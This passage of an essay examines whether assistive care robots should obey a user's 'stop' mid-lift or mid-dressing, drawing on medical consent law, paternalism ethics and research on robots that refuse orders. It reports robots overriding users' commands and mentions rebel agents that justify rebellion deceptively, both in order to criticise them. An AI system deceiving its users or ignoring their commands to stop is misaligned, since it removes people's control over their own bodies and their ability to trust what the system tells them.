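If the user wants to carry on, the situation may have changed since the robot stopped. During a ten-second pause, the woman may have moved a foot, and the man in the half-finished jacket may have bent his elbow. If the robot continued its old movement, it could pull the sleeve against the joint. The dressing robot resumes where it left off but can update its path using a camera that tracks the user's arm. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, a paused skill also resumed based on what the robot saw at that moment.

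Research on how robots resume interrupted tasks is only beginning. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), robots built for interruption generally stop or change the affected action, then revise their plan to continue safely. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) deals with robots that interrupt a journey to carry out a new task and then return to the journey. It notes that existing navigation tests do not examine this return systematically.

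*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps listening while a humanoid moves and remembers which parts of a task it has finished. In 164 simulated service cases, it succeeded in both the task and the interaction 84.8 percent of the time with one underlying model and 91.5 percent with another. On a real robot, it passed 92 percent of tests of single abilities but only 63.3 percent of complete tasks. Chen and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed response time, and they leave safety to the control layers below the system. This division also makes sense for assistive robots, because the lower layers can halt the arm and the slower system can then discuss what to do next.

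After a "stop", a robot may remember the unfinished task, but it should leave the task suspended until the user brings it up. A robot that offers the lift again every minute still questions the user repeatedly, just at longer intervals.

### How much control do people want?

Some users might find it tiresome to be asked and prefer a robot that acts without asking. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university about how much control they would want over a household robot. Participants watched a video of the Stretch robot and read descriptions of four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about their sense of agency, meaning how much they would feel in control of their actions and the results.

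| Version | Who programs or steers it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user steers | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user's demonstrations | The user programs | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer programs | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | An outsider steers | 1.4 |

The predictions come from a statistical model of the answers, in which an outsider's involvement lowers the rating by about 2.0 points and autonomous action lowers it by about 0.9. When both apply, the drop is about 1.0 point smaller than the sum of the two. Trust in the outsider adds 1.25 points, which would bring the professional's robot to 2.6, about level with the one the user taught.

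Participants also ranked the four versions for various tasks, and Yang and colleagues analysed the rankings for six of them. For watering plants and fetching the post, most participants preferred one of the two autonomous versions. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the version they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. They wanted to be more involved when the task was riskier, and when the helper was a robot rather than a person.

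This suggests that users would want a say in what happens halfway through a lift, which is riskier than fetching the post. It also suggests that a user might feel more in control of the robot's defaults if she had set them herself, for instance by choosing beforehand whether the robot should put her in the chair after a long silence. The evidence is indirect because participants only imagined using the robots, Yang and colleagues did not study people with disabilities, and none of the six tasks involved a robot lifting or dressing anyone.

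*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 200 papers, describes an assistive robot as one that chooses its own actions but takes its goal from the user. On this view, the robot may decide how to hold the woman steady, but she decides whether she still wants to stand up. A default she chose last week can guide the robot when she is silent, but it shouldn't outweigh what she says during the lift.

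## Does respect for the user's autonomy settle the matter?

The robot is lifting the woman's body, so she decides whether she still wants to stand up. This principle is usually called respect for autonomy, where autonomy roughly means running one's own life by one's own decisions. If only autonomy mattered, the robot should obey every "stop" at once. But she may not know what stopping will do to her, she may be too confused to decide, or her decision may put someone else at risk.

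### The case for obeying at once

Nobody may handle another adult's body without permission, even to help them. In England, the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), written for health staff, applies this principle to everything from major operations to "assistance with dressing", and warns that touching a patient without valid consent may be battery.

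A person who is able to decide may withdraw permission at any time, even halfway through a task, so permission at the start is not enough. If the woman agrees to the lift, the robot may begin, but it may continue only until she changes her mind.

She also doesn't owe anyone a reason. The Department of Health describes the case of Ms B, who was paralysed in all four limbs and asked her doctors to switch off her ventilator. The court found that she had the capacity to refuse treatment and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully. If a patient may refuse a machine she will die without, a woman should not need to explain why she wants to stay in her armchair. Requiring users to give the robot a reason would also be hardest on those whose speech is slow or slurred.

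A refusal carries more weight than a demand. Under English law, patients can refuse a treatment but can't insist on a particular one. The robot may have good grounds to decline if the woman says "lift me higher", but those grounds don't automatically apply when she says "stop".

The argument from autonomy is strongest for lifting, dressing and feeding, where the robot holds the user's body or is about to put something into it. It is weaker when the robot is crossing the kitchen with the soup, because it isn't touching the man at the table. His authority to stop it then depends on his say over his own household, and a lodger waiting for her lunch may have some say too.

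Taken literally, the argument would also require the robot to let go of the woman if she withdraws her consent to being touched while half-raised, since every further second in its arms is unwanted contact. Almost nobody who says "stop" in that position wants this. She is probably withdrawing permission for the lift while still relying on the robot to get her out of it safely. This is a guess, so she must be able to correct it, for instance by saying "don't put me down, just keep still". Respect for her autonomy requires the robot to give up the lift, but it leaves open much of what the robot should do next.

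### Patients who say "stop"

Doctors have faced the same problem for decades, because patients sometimes change their minds when stopping is dangerous. The leading Canadian case concerned Giovanna Ciarlariello, who was having her second cerebral angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels in the brain. She began to hyperventilate and asked the doctors to stop. The procedure later resumed and left her quadriplegic. She sued for negligence and battery, and after her death her estate took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993).

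The court dismissed the claims because she had given informed consent to the resumption. It also said that when a patient withdraws consent partway through a procedure, doctors must stop unless stopping would "seriously endanger the patient". To resume, they need fresh consent, and they must first tell the patient about any material change in the risks or in anything else that could affect her decision to continue. If there is a dispute, the doctor has to show that the patient understood.

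The rule on resuming is useful for robots too. If the woman says "all right, carry on" after a pause, she is making a new decision, and she needs to know what has changed since the last one. If the robot has detected that her left foot has slid forward ten centimetres, it should tell her before lifting her any further, because she agreed to a lift with both feet under her.

The Department of Health advises practitioners to stop "if at all possible" when a person objects during treatment, find out what is troubling them, and explain what will happen if the procedure is left unfinished. It adds that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and that reassurance may then persuade the patient to let the practitioner continue. If stopping would genuinely put the person's life at risk, the practitioner "may be entitled to continue until that risk no longer applies". On this basis, a surgeon could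 close a bleeding artery but not then finish the operation.

The remark about cries of pain is easy to misuse. Under the guidance, the practitioner stops if possible and then finds out what the patient meant. A robot that classed "stop" as a cry of pain and kept lifting while it reassured the user would have skipped the first step, which is to stop.

Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* gives doctors in Ireland similar advice. Doctors should stop as soon as it is safe, then explain the consequences without implying coercion, and tell patients that stopping will not compromise their care. That reassurance would matter in a care home, where a resident may worry that nobody will help her later if she stops the robot.

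American courts consider the question after something has gone wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals can be sued for battery when patients say 'stop'* reports an appeals court ruling on an exam that a patient said she had tried to end. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to establish whether she had said "stop" and whether the technologists could have stopped sooner. Worcester Medicine (2020) adds that, under this Massachusetts ruling, complaints of pain and discomfort are not enough to withdraw consent. A court can reasonably require clear words before it holds a hospital liable for battery, but a robot should pause even if the user only groans.

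| Source | When staff must stop | What allows them to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of Canada | When the patient withdraws consent | Stopping would seriously endanger the patient |
| Department of Health | If at all possible, when the person objects | Stopping would genuinely put the person's life at risk |
| Medical Protection | As soon as it is safe | Stopping is not yet safe |
| Becker's Hospital Review, on the Massachusetts ruling | When the patient unambiguously withdraws consent | Stopping is not medically feasible |

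None of these rules lets staff continue because they have nearly finished or because starting again would be a nuisance. They differ in how much danger justifies continuing. The English exception is the narrowest because it mentions only a risk to life, although "if at all possible" presumably allows a practitioner to continue if stopping would break the patient's arm. The Massachusetts test would be the easiest for a robot maker to exploit, because the maker could build a lift that cannot stop halfway and then argue that stopping was not feasible.

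### Where the analogy fails

The exception for danger relies on a person who sees the patient, judges the danger and is responsible for the decision. In England, health staff who ignore the rules on consent risk legal action and may also have to answer to their professional body. Neither applies to a robot, and the people who might be held responsible for it, such as its maker or the care home, chose its behaviour months earlier, without knowing whom it would be holding or why she would say "stop".

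The exception depends on whether a danger is serious enough to outweigh her refusal. A robot can't measure that with a force sensor, though it may measure the load on her knees better than a nurse can.

The danger of stopping also tends to have a different source. 39 Essex Chambers' *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* summarises an English case about a woman who was having an angiogram of her heart. The staff found a life-threatening blockage in an artery and treated it. She later argued that she had withdrawn her consent partway through, but the judge rejected the claim, partly because stopping would have killed her. Her illness had created that danger, and the staff could not have removed it beforehand. When a lifting robot cannot stop without dropping someone, the danger usually comes from the robot's design. A maker who relied on the doctors' exception would be using a design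 fault to excuse the robot's failure to stop when told, and machinery law requires the maker to remove that fault instead.

Finishing an assistive task is also usually less important. Mrs Connolly needed the procedure to survive, but a person left with a jacket half on is rarely in danger of dying. Even a robot with a doctor's judgement would therefore seldom have grounds to continue.

The doctors' rule also assumes that someone else is in the room, but some of the best reasons for using a robot depend on nobody else being there. In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) argue that people may prefer a robot's help with using the toilet, showering and getting dressed. Most adults do these things alone, and another person's presence can feel like a loss of dignity. But if a user says "stop" in the shower, there may be no carer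 to decide whether stopping is too dangerous. The robot therefore needs a simple rule that favours stopping and a way to call someone.

### Mill's bridge and the unwanted lunch

A robot that carries on for the user's own good after being told to stop is acting paternalistically. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) adopts the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's classic definition, under which paternalism is interference with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Paternalism is soft if the person's choice is uninformed or not voluntary, and hard if it is informed and voluntary.

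The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge were only risky, the official should warn the man and let him choose, unless he was a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

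A similar case can arise during a lift. Suppose the robot is moving the woman from her armchair to a wheelchair and has turned her a quarter of the way round. She says "stop, let go", thinking that the armchair is still behind her. If the robot let go, she would fall to the floor, so it keeps hold of her and says, "The chair isn't behind you." Once she has heard this, which takes about two seconds, holding her can no longer be justified as protecting her from a mistake. Nor does her mistake justify completing the transfer, just as pulling the man off the bridge doesn't entitle Mill's official to march him home.

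Hard paternalism, by contrast, overrides an informed choice. Suppose a man who has been losing weight says "stop" halfway through lunch. His doctor has told him what will happen if he keeps losing weight, and he understands but has had enough. A robot that kept bringing the spoon to his lips could do him some good, and a few more spoonfuls would annoy him only briefly. But the same reasoning applies at every meal, and after a month he would have no say over what goes into his mouth. The Department of Health distinguishes offering food, which is part of basic care, from forcing it on someone. Carers should respect a refusal of basic care from a patient who has the capacity to decide, but go on offering it. So the robot should put the spoon down, and someone can offer him food again later.

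Because soft paternalism is easier to defend, designers may be tempted to apply it too widely. A designer who believes that no sensible person would stop a lift halfway could treat every "stop" as a misunderstanding. English law guards against this by allowing people to make unwise decisions. A patient who denies that his foot is gangrenous, despite obvious evidence, may lack the capacity to decide about it, but one who accepts the diagnosis and still refuses the operation may just have different values from the surgeon's. A robot can apply roughly the same test by trying to name the fact that the user has missed. "The chair isn't behind you" is a fact, whereas "you'd be better off standing" is an opinion about how she should live. If the robot can't name such a fact, it has little basis for assuming that she has misunderstood.

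Protecting somebody else is not paternalism. A carer might have her shoulder under the woman's left arm while the robot supports the right. If the robot went slack on hearing "stop", the carer would suddenly bear most of the weight and could injure her back. The woman's consent governs what happens to her own body, so she cannot accept that risk on the carer's behalf. But the robot can protect the carer by holding on, without finishing the lift. Similarly, if the man at the table says "stop" just as the mug passes over a crawling baby, the robot should move the mug aside before coming to rest, but it need not deliver the soup.

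### Capacity

Under the English rules that the Department of Health describes, a person has decision-making capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her decision. Blinking or squeezing a hand is enough to communicate. Staff must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and they must judge it for the particular decision at the time she makes it. A woman who cannot manage her savings may still be able to decide whether to leave her chair.

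Capacity can also change within minutes, because panic, shock, fatigue, pain and medication can all reduce it temporarily. People often say "stop" when they are in pain or panicking, so if the word counted only when they had capacity, it could fail when they needed it most. The Department of Health says staff should not assume that someone in pain or panic lacks capacity, and that even when a patient does lack it, staff should not use this "as an excuse to ignore distress".

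The Connolly case shows that the worry is real. Besides the danger to her life, the judge relied on the drugs the staff had given her. According to 39 Essex Chambers, she failed to satisfy the court that she had the capacity to withdraw consent, or that she had withdrawn it. This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of capacity, under which others would have to show that she lacked it. Nobody should build this reasoning into a robot, because its maker could then argue that anyone who takes strong painkillers cannot validly say "stop".

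A robot also couldn't meet the legal requirements that apply when a person lacks capacity. Staff then have to act in her best interests, which involves considering her past and present wishes, consulting the people who know her, where appropriate, and asking whether she is likely to regain capacity and whether the decision can wait. A robot can't consult those people in the middle of a lift, but it can usually postpone the decision by putting her back in the chair. Its first response is therefore the same whether or not she has capacity, and people can decide what to do next once she is sitting down. Medical Protection similarly advises doctors to comply if patients who lack capacity indicate that they want a procedure to stop because of pain or discomfort.

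Dementia makes it harder to decide what should happen after the robot stops. A man with dementia might say "stop" every morning when the sleeve touches his hand, yet be cheerful about his jacket ten minutes later. If everyone treated each "stop" as final, he would go out in the cold without the jacket, but a robot that ignored him would be forcing clothes onto a frightened man every day. A carer could try a looser jacket, wait until after breakfast, or dress him by hand while chatting to him. If he cannot weigh the decision himself, the law allows others to decide that dressing him is in his best interests, but they should review that decision as he changes. The robot should still stop each time, because it can't tell his habitual protest from one caused by a sprained wrist.

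### When a carer says "carry on"

Suppose the woman says "stop" and her daughter says "ignore her, she always does this". The daughter may well be right, but if her mother has capacity, the daughter's instruction has no legal force in England. Even if her mother lacks capacity, a relative can consent for her only with formal authority, normally a lasting power of attorney, a document in which a person appoints someone to make such decisions for her. A robot can't easily check whether this document exists, what limits it sets or whether the mother currently has capacity. It can obey the "stop" and leave the two of them to settle the disagreement.

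The daughter could also get her way less openly, by pressing her mother to say yes. The Department of Health warns that partners and family members can put pressure on a patient, and that staff may need to see the person alone. If a carer leans over and says "tell it to carry on, Mum", and she does, she may not actually want the robot to continue, and the robot won't always be able to tell. A care home could at least look into cases where a resident regularly says "stop" and then agrees to continue only when a particular relative is present.

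If the carer says "stop" while the user wants to continue, the robot should still halt first, because the carer may have seen a slipping foot. If there is no danger, the user should then decide whether to continue, because otherwise a nervous carer could keep the user in the chair all day.

Professionals disagree about such requests. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study that asked caregivers and medical staff to consider a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom with a camera, and an older person who asks it to stop filming. The medical staff were concerned about dignity and about respecting the request, while the caregivers considered the observation necessary for their duties. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of the person's joints instead of storing the camera images.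 This removed part of the conflict, but not for someone who doesn't want a camera in the bathroom at all.

Older people also seem to favour user control of a robot slightly more than caregivers do. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 people aged 60 or over who attended day care units in Poland, and 53 professional caregivers, including students near the end of their courses. Each group spent about 60 to 90 minutes with TIAGo, a humanoid robot, and then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

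| Statement | Older adults | Caregivers | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.003 |
| The older person should be able to switch it off in specific situations | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| The older person should be able to send it to its docking station and keep it there | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.14 |
| If its owner switches it off, it should switch itself back on after a while | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.004 |

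The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups held the same views. The differences in the first two rows are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and both groups clearly agreed with the statements. The groups differed significantly on 18 of the 34 statements, and the older participants gave the higher rating on all 18, including on whether the robot should be a companion. The gap on control may partly reflect this general enthusiasm. The last row doesn't fit a simple wish for control either, since a robot that switches itself back on is harder to keep off.

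The survey question about switching the robot off mentioned friends' visits and privacy, and TIAGo did not lift anyone, so the survey is only weak evidence of what people would want when a robot has lifted them halfway out of a chair. Tobis and colleagues also mention earlier research in which family and professional caregivers disagreed about whether older people should be in charge of the robot, mainly because of security concerns. If only the caregivers set up the robot, the user may have less control than she would have chosen.

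### What care-robot ethicists propose

Liedo takes the firmest position. She writes about ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and make their own decisions. It would fetch things, help with eating and drinking, and collect information about the user's health. She argues that such a robot should never act paternalistically, and that the user should always be able to tell it to go away or stop any action. These users are presumably capable of deciding for themselves, and prejudice about age already leads others to doubt it. Family members and health staff can also handle any conflict between what a user wants and what is good for her, so nobody needs to delegate it to a machine.

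Liedo also relies on an argument by Tsung-Hsing Ho, who thinks that paternalism is permissible only within the right kind of relationship. A relative who tries to get an older woman to give up salt may be acting permissibly, but a stranger who did so would be presumptuous. A robot can't have the relationship that would entitle it to interfere. Liedo does allow a robot to take part in paternalistic acts that people decide on and supervise.

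Ho's argument works well for the salt example but less well for Mill's bridge. Mill's official has no relationship with the man he seizes, and most people would thank a stranger who pulled them out of the path of a bus. A relationship therefore seems to matter much more for hard paternalism than for soft. Liedo's "never" is too strong if it forbids the robot to keep hold of a woman who wrongly thinks there is a chair behind her. It is much more convincing as a ban on finishing the lift. Her view also leaves out the most difficult users, because she holds that someone who loses capacity is no longer suited to this type of robot. That may work for a lasting decline, but a person already in the robot's arms can panic and lose capacity for ten minutes.

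Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robot care, offer an example that supports limits on obeying the user. As Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) recount it in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, we may not want a lifting robot to release someone over the side of a high balcony, even if she is mentally competent and asks it to. The ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper reply that a human helper who respected her autonomy would also refuse, so the limit has nothing to do with robots.

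The balcony example is also a poor guide to how a robot should respond to "stop", because the woman is asking the robot to do something to her. If the robot were carrying her towards the railing and she said "stop", everyone would want it to obey.

The Sharkeys also ask who is responsible if a robot obeys an older person's command and someone gets hurt. It's a fair question, and it could lead a maker to build a robot that obeys less. But the maker would be in a worse position if the person told the robot to stop and it carried on and hurt her.

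Sorell and Draper put autonomy first. Their framework for robots in older people's homes has six values, which Zhong and Schmiedel list as autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. Focus groups of older people and carers agreed that autonomy should take priority, except where safety was at risk. This exception is too broad for a "stop" command. Every lift carries some risk, so safety could always justify finishing it. The medical rule is better because it depends specifically on whether stopping is dangerous.

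Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe start from the nature of the activity. They distinguish activities that are mainly goal-directed, done for a result, such as travelling somewhere by car, from practice-oriented ones, done for their own sake, such as spending an evening with friends. Lifting a person can be either. One person may see it as transport from bed to wheelchair and prefer a machine that does it efficiently. Another may see it as a moment of trust and human contact, in which a carer can also notice how the person is doing. Since both views are legitimate, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would rather let older people decide how others should treat them.

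Both views also support obeying "stop", for different reasons. If the lift is transport, it has no purpose once she no longer wants to be moved. If it is a moment of trust, a robot that finishes over her protest spoils it, even if she ends up safely on her feet. The approach helps less with the hard cases, because it is mainly about when to use robots, and Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe leave the limits of autonomy open. They also accept that a nursing home cannot always grant residents' preferences. That is true of a request for a particular nurse at seven o'clock, but much less convincing for a refusal, because honouring one rarely takes more staff than coming back later does.

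They also warn that economic pressure could leave people with no alternative to a robot. A resident who never chose the robot needs a "stop" that works even more, since it may be the only choice she still has about the lift.

### Agreeing in advance to a delay

A user might want the robot to ignore a command to stop for a moment. Suppose a man is learning to stand again after a stroke. Every morning his thigh cramps halfway up, he shouts "stop", the robot lowers him, and five minutes later he wishes he had kept going. He asks his physiotherapist to set the robot to carry on for three seconds after his first "stop", by which time the cramp has usually passed.

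There is a good case for granting his request. He is calm when he makes it, he knows his own cramps, and refusing would be rather paternalistic. Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

But when the man shouts on Thursday, he knows how his leg feels, which he didn't know when he made the agreement on Monday. It may be the usual cramp or a tearing muscle. Ulysses' sailors knew why he was pleading with them, but this man shouts the same word in either case, so the robot can't tell from the word alone which it is. At 10 centimetres a second, a three-second delay also raises him another 30 centimetres, which could be most of the remaining lift.

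English law gives such an agreement little force. People can refuse treatment in advance, and staff must follow a valid refusal that applies to the situation. An advance request for treatment is only a preference that staff must consider. Both apply only once the person has lost capacity, and until then the person can withdraw an advance decision at any time. If the man has capacity when he shouts, he is withdrawing what he agreed to on Monday. If he has lost it, the agreement is evidence of what he would want, which the people deciding for him should take into account.

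Agreeing beforehand on how the robot should stop avoids most of these difficulties. If a user arranges for "stop" to mean "lower me slowly, don't hold me there", she is defining the word, and the robot still obeys her at once. The man could get most of what he wants this way, without the robot ever moving against his instructions. When he said "stop", it would hold him still for three seconds instead of lowering him immediately, and if the cramp passed, he could tell it to continue from the same height.

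If holding makes the cramp worse and he still wants the delay, he should have another signal, such as a squeeze bulb in his hand, that stops the robot immediately. The agreement should lapse when his condition changes. The Department of Health similarly says that consent generally remains valid indefinitely but may need renewing if the patient's condition has changed significantly. The delay also has to be his own idea. If a care home made it a condition of using the robot, he would be agreeing under pressure, and consent given under pressure is not valid.

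## Do the arguments for robots that refuse orders apply to "stop"?

A robot that delays a stop because its user asked for the delay is still following one of her instructions. Some roboticists go further and argue that an assistive robot should sometimes refuse its user's orders. A maker could cite their work to defend a robot that finishes a lift after the woman has said "stop". But nearly all their examples are about orders to do something, and a robot that refuses such an order usually does less than if it had obeyed.

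### Five checks before obeying

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for the speaker?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate a principle?

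They programmed a Nao, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, to apply a simple version of these checks. The robot first works out whether a remark is an order at all. If it has no plan for carrying the order out, it says that it doesn't know how. Otherwise it decides whether to adopt the order as a goal, using the rule

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

where α is the robot and φ is what the speaker wants. In words, the robot adopts the goal if it is obliged to carry out the order and has no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor can oblige it to do most things, but only an administrator can oblige it to do certain reserved ones. The robot has permission to leave an order undone if carrying it out could possibly harm anyone, including the robot itself. If it adopts the goal but the attempt fails, it gives the reason.

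In the main demonstration, the robot stands at the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it refuses and explains why. The person repeats the order, and the robot answers that walking forward is unsafe. Then the person says "I will catch you", which the robot accepts as an exception, and it walks off the edge. The World Economic Forum (2015) describes two companion videos. In one, a robot refuses to walk into an obstacle. In the other, someone asks a robot to disable its obstacle detection, and the robot replies that the speaker is not authorised to do that.

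Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that these are proofs of concept. The robot could not check whether the person would catch it, so a liar could have made it fall.

Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes more realistic dangers. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil on the salad, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen. It pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. A prankster orders a care robot to buy him a pizza, and it leaves an elderly woman asleep on a park bench. A man tells his self-driving car to go faster on black ice, and it crashes. If the robots had refused, they would have kept the bottle upright, stayed by the bench and driven slowly.

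Scheutz's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, in Scientific American, gives the general rule that a robot is "allowed to not perform" an ordered action that could cause harm.

### Guide dogs and rebel agents

Guide dogs learn to obey their handlers but also to ignore unsafe commands. "Hop up" is the usual command to get a stalled dog moving, but if a blind man says it while a car is approaching, the dog stays on the pavement. This is intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command because obeying it would endanger the person who gave it or defeat their aims.

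In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) propose building a robot that can do the same. At the crossing, it would need to treat the man's safety as a standing objective, find out where he wants to go, and infer which crossing he plans to use. It would then check whether stepping forward now conflicts with his safety and, if so, decide what to do. In this last stage, which they call mediation, the robot might just stop and wait for the car to pass, or it might lead him to another crossing.

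Unlike a white cane fitted with sensors, this robot could also hold the man back with "a reasonable amount of force", so intelligent disobedience can involve using physical force on someone. But the robot would hold him back only briefly, to keep him out of the road, and he could presumably let go of its handle.

A second paper, *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021), compares intelligent disobedience with the broader idea of rebel agents, AI systems that can refuse goals or plans or oppose what others do. A rebel agent may disobey because it misunderstood an order, or for purposes unrelated to the user's or even in conflict with them. Intelligent disobedience is the special case in which designers deliberately let the robot disobey for the user's benefit. One of the paper's examples is a wheelchair that brakes on a congested road while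 its driver keeps pressing the accelerator.

The broader class includes behaviour nobody should want in a care robot. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses agents that can justify a rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". A lifting robot that invented a reason for not stopping would be worse than one that gave no reason, because the woman might believe it.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes intelligent disobedience for a service robot in an elderly care home. *R-HTN* (2026), on planning agents that can rebel, uses the example of drones that should avoid hazard zones when a user sends them to destinations.

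Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sorts disobedience into six levels by how much autonomy the machine has, with an example of each. In three of the examples, the machine stops or pauses its task. A factory arm halts because of a faulty motor (which only looks like disobedience), a robotic vacuum refuses to continue cleaning because a small animal is in its path, and a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding. In the other three, the machine does more than it was told to. A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency, a digital agronomist changes what a farm grows, and a grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction.

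The grammar checker is the example closest to a robot that ignores "stop", because the program goes ahead after the user has said no. It is also the least convincing example, because Mirsky writes elsewhere in the paper that the user of such a tool should decide whether to accept a correction. A user can also undo an unwanted comma, unlike a bruised shoulder. Mirsky notes that in fields such as surgery, where goals are complex and clear rules are scarce, ethical concerns encourage designs that "err on the side of compliance". The same concerns surely apply to lifting a person.

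### How people react when a robot refuses

The best-known experiments on tools that resist their users come from the University of Bristol, where researchers built handheld robots with motorised tips. *Researchers develop intelligent handheld robots* (2015) describes a tool with three levels of autonomy. At the highest level, it could correct a wrong action or refuse to perform it. People used the tool to arrange tiles and to aim at points in a simulated painting task. They tended to prefer the fully autonomous tool and found the work less demanding with it.

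Their comments were more mixed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tools Understand What You Want to Do, Help You Do It*, some complained that the tool would not go where they wanted, especially at the middle level of autonomy. In the tiling task, some preferred more control. One user felt less responsible for the result in autonomous mode, because a mistake would be "the robot's fault".

In a later experiment, reported in *Rebellion and Obedience*, Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019) deliberately made the tool resist. People copied a pattern of blocks on a screen while the tool predicted from their gaze which block or position they wanted next. The tool moved towards that target in one mode, towards the least likely one in another, and towards a random one in a third. Among the 18 people whose data they analysed, frustration was higher when the tool rebelled than when it followed (P =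 0.019). They found no effect on speed or overall workload. One participant disliked the robot doing "its own thing", while another found the task easier because it took less thought.

The rebelling tool avoided the user's target whether or not it was a good choice, so the experiment shows how people react to being thwarted rather than corrected. In both Bristol studies, users also held the robot and could pull its tip away from the wrong tile, but a woman in a lifting robot's arms cannot correct it that way.

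More recently, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate robots in written scenarios involving plainly unsafe orders, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants judged refusals safest and most trustworthy when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly, and most empathic when it expressed concern.

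Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulation for training robots to refuse. In it, a safety violation can happen only if the robot complies with a risky order, so refusing never injures anyone. That simplification is fair for crates but would be badly wrong for "stop", because a robot that refuses to stop may be hurting the user.

Refusals can also change what people ask for. In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in Scientific American, people had to order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had proudly claimed as its own work. Everyone had it knock that tower down when it obeyed without protest, but 12 of 23 people left the tower standing when it objected and finally knelt and made a sobbing noise. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters, and this experiment shows one reason why. A lifting robot that protested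 "but we're nearly there!" might talk a woman out of a stop she needed.

### What changes when the order is "stop"

The five checks have a different effect when the order is to stop. In the table below, a man orders soup and a woman says "stop" during a lift. In each row, the order fails one check, so the robot refuses it.

| Failed check | The order for soup | "Stop" during the lift |
|---|---|---|
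| Knowledge | No soup arrives | The robot keeps lifting because it has no plan for stopping |
| Capacity | No soup arrives | It keeps lifting because it cannot hold her at that height |
| Timing | The soup arrives later | It finishes the lift first |
| Social role | A stranger gets no soup | It keeps lifting because she is only a resident |
| Permissibility | The robot explains the danger | It keeps lifting because stopping might hurt her |

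The worst likely result in the middle column is that a man goes hungry, whereas in the last column the robot keeps moving someone who has told it to stop. The time the checks take also matters more in the last column, because the robot may still be lifting while it runs them.

The safety rule causes the most trouble. Almost any stop could harm someone, if only by a jolt, so a robot that applied the rule to "stop" would be allowed to ignore nearly every stop command. The rule covers the harm from obeying an order but not the harm from disobeying it. That omission is harmless when a robot at the edge of a table refuses to walk forward, because the robot just stands there. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the rule for that kind of order, and the orders in their main demonstration are to sit down, stand up and walk forward.

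The examples in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) have the same limit. The paper lists ten orders that a machine might refuse, including fetching a beer for an alcoholic, making an illegal U-turn and sending phishing emails, but none is an order to stop.

A robot that refuses "stop" goes on doing to the user what she has told it to stop doing. Refusing "lift me higher" leaves her where she was, but refusing "stop" takes her somewhere she has said she does not want to go. Although stopping is also an action, this difference matters more than whether the motors are running. A humanoid in mid-step has to put its foot down to stop, and a robot in a powered hold uses its motors the whole time.

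Refusing to act can also cause harm. If a robot declines to fetch an inhaler, someone could die. This is a good reason to make robots justify some ordinary refusals more carefully, but not a reason to let them ignore "stop".

### How sure the robot would have to be

Suppose the robot judges that an order is dangerous, and let q be the probability that it is right. If it is right, obeying does harm R. If it is wrong, refusing does harm W. The comparison works as it did for an uncertain "stop" signal, so refusing is better only when

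q > W / (W + R)

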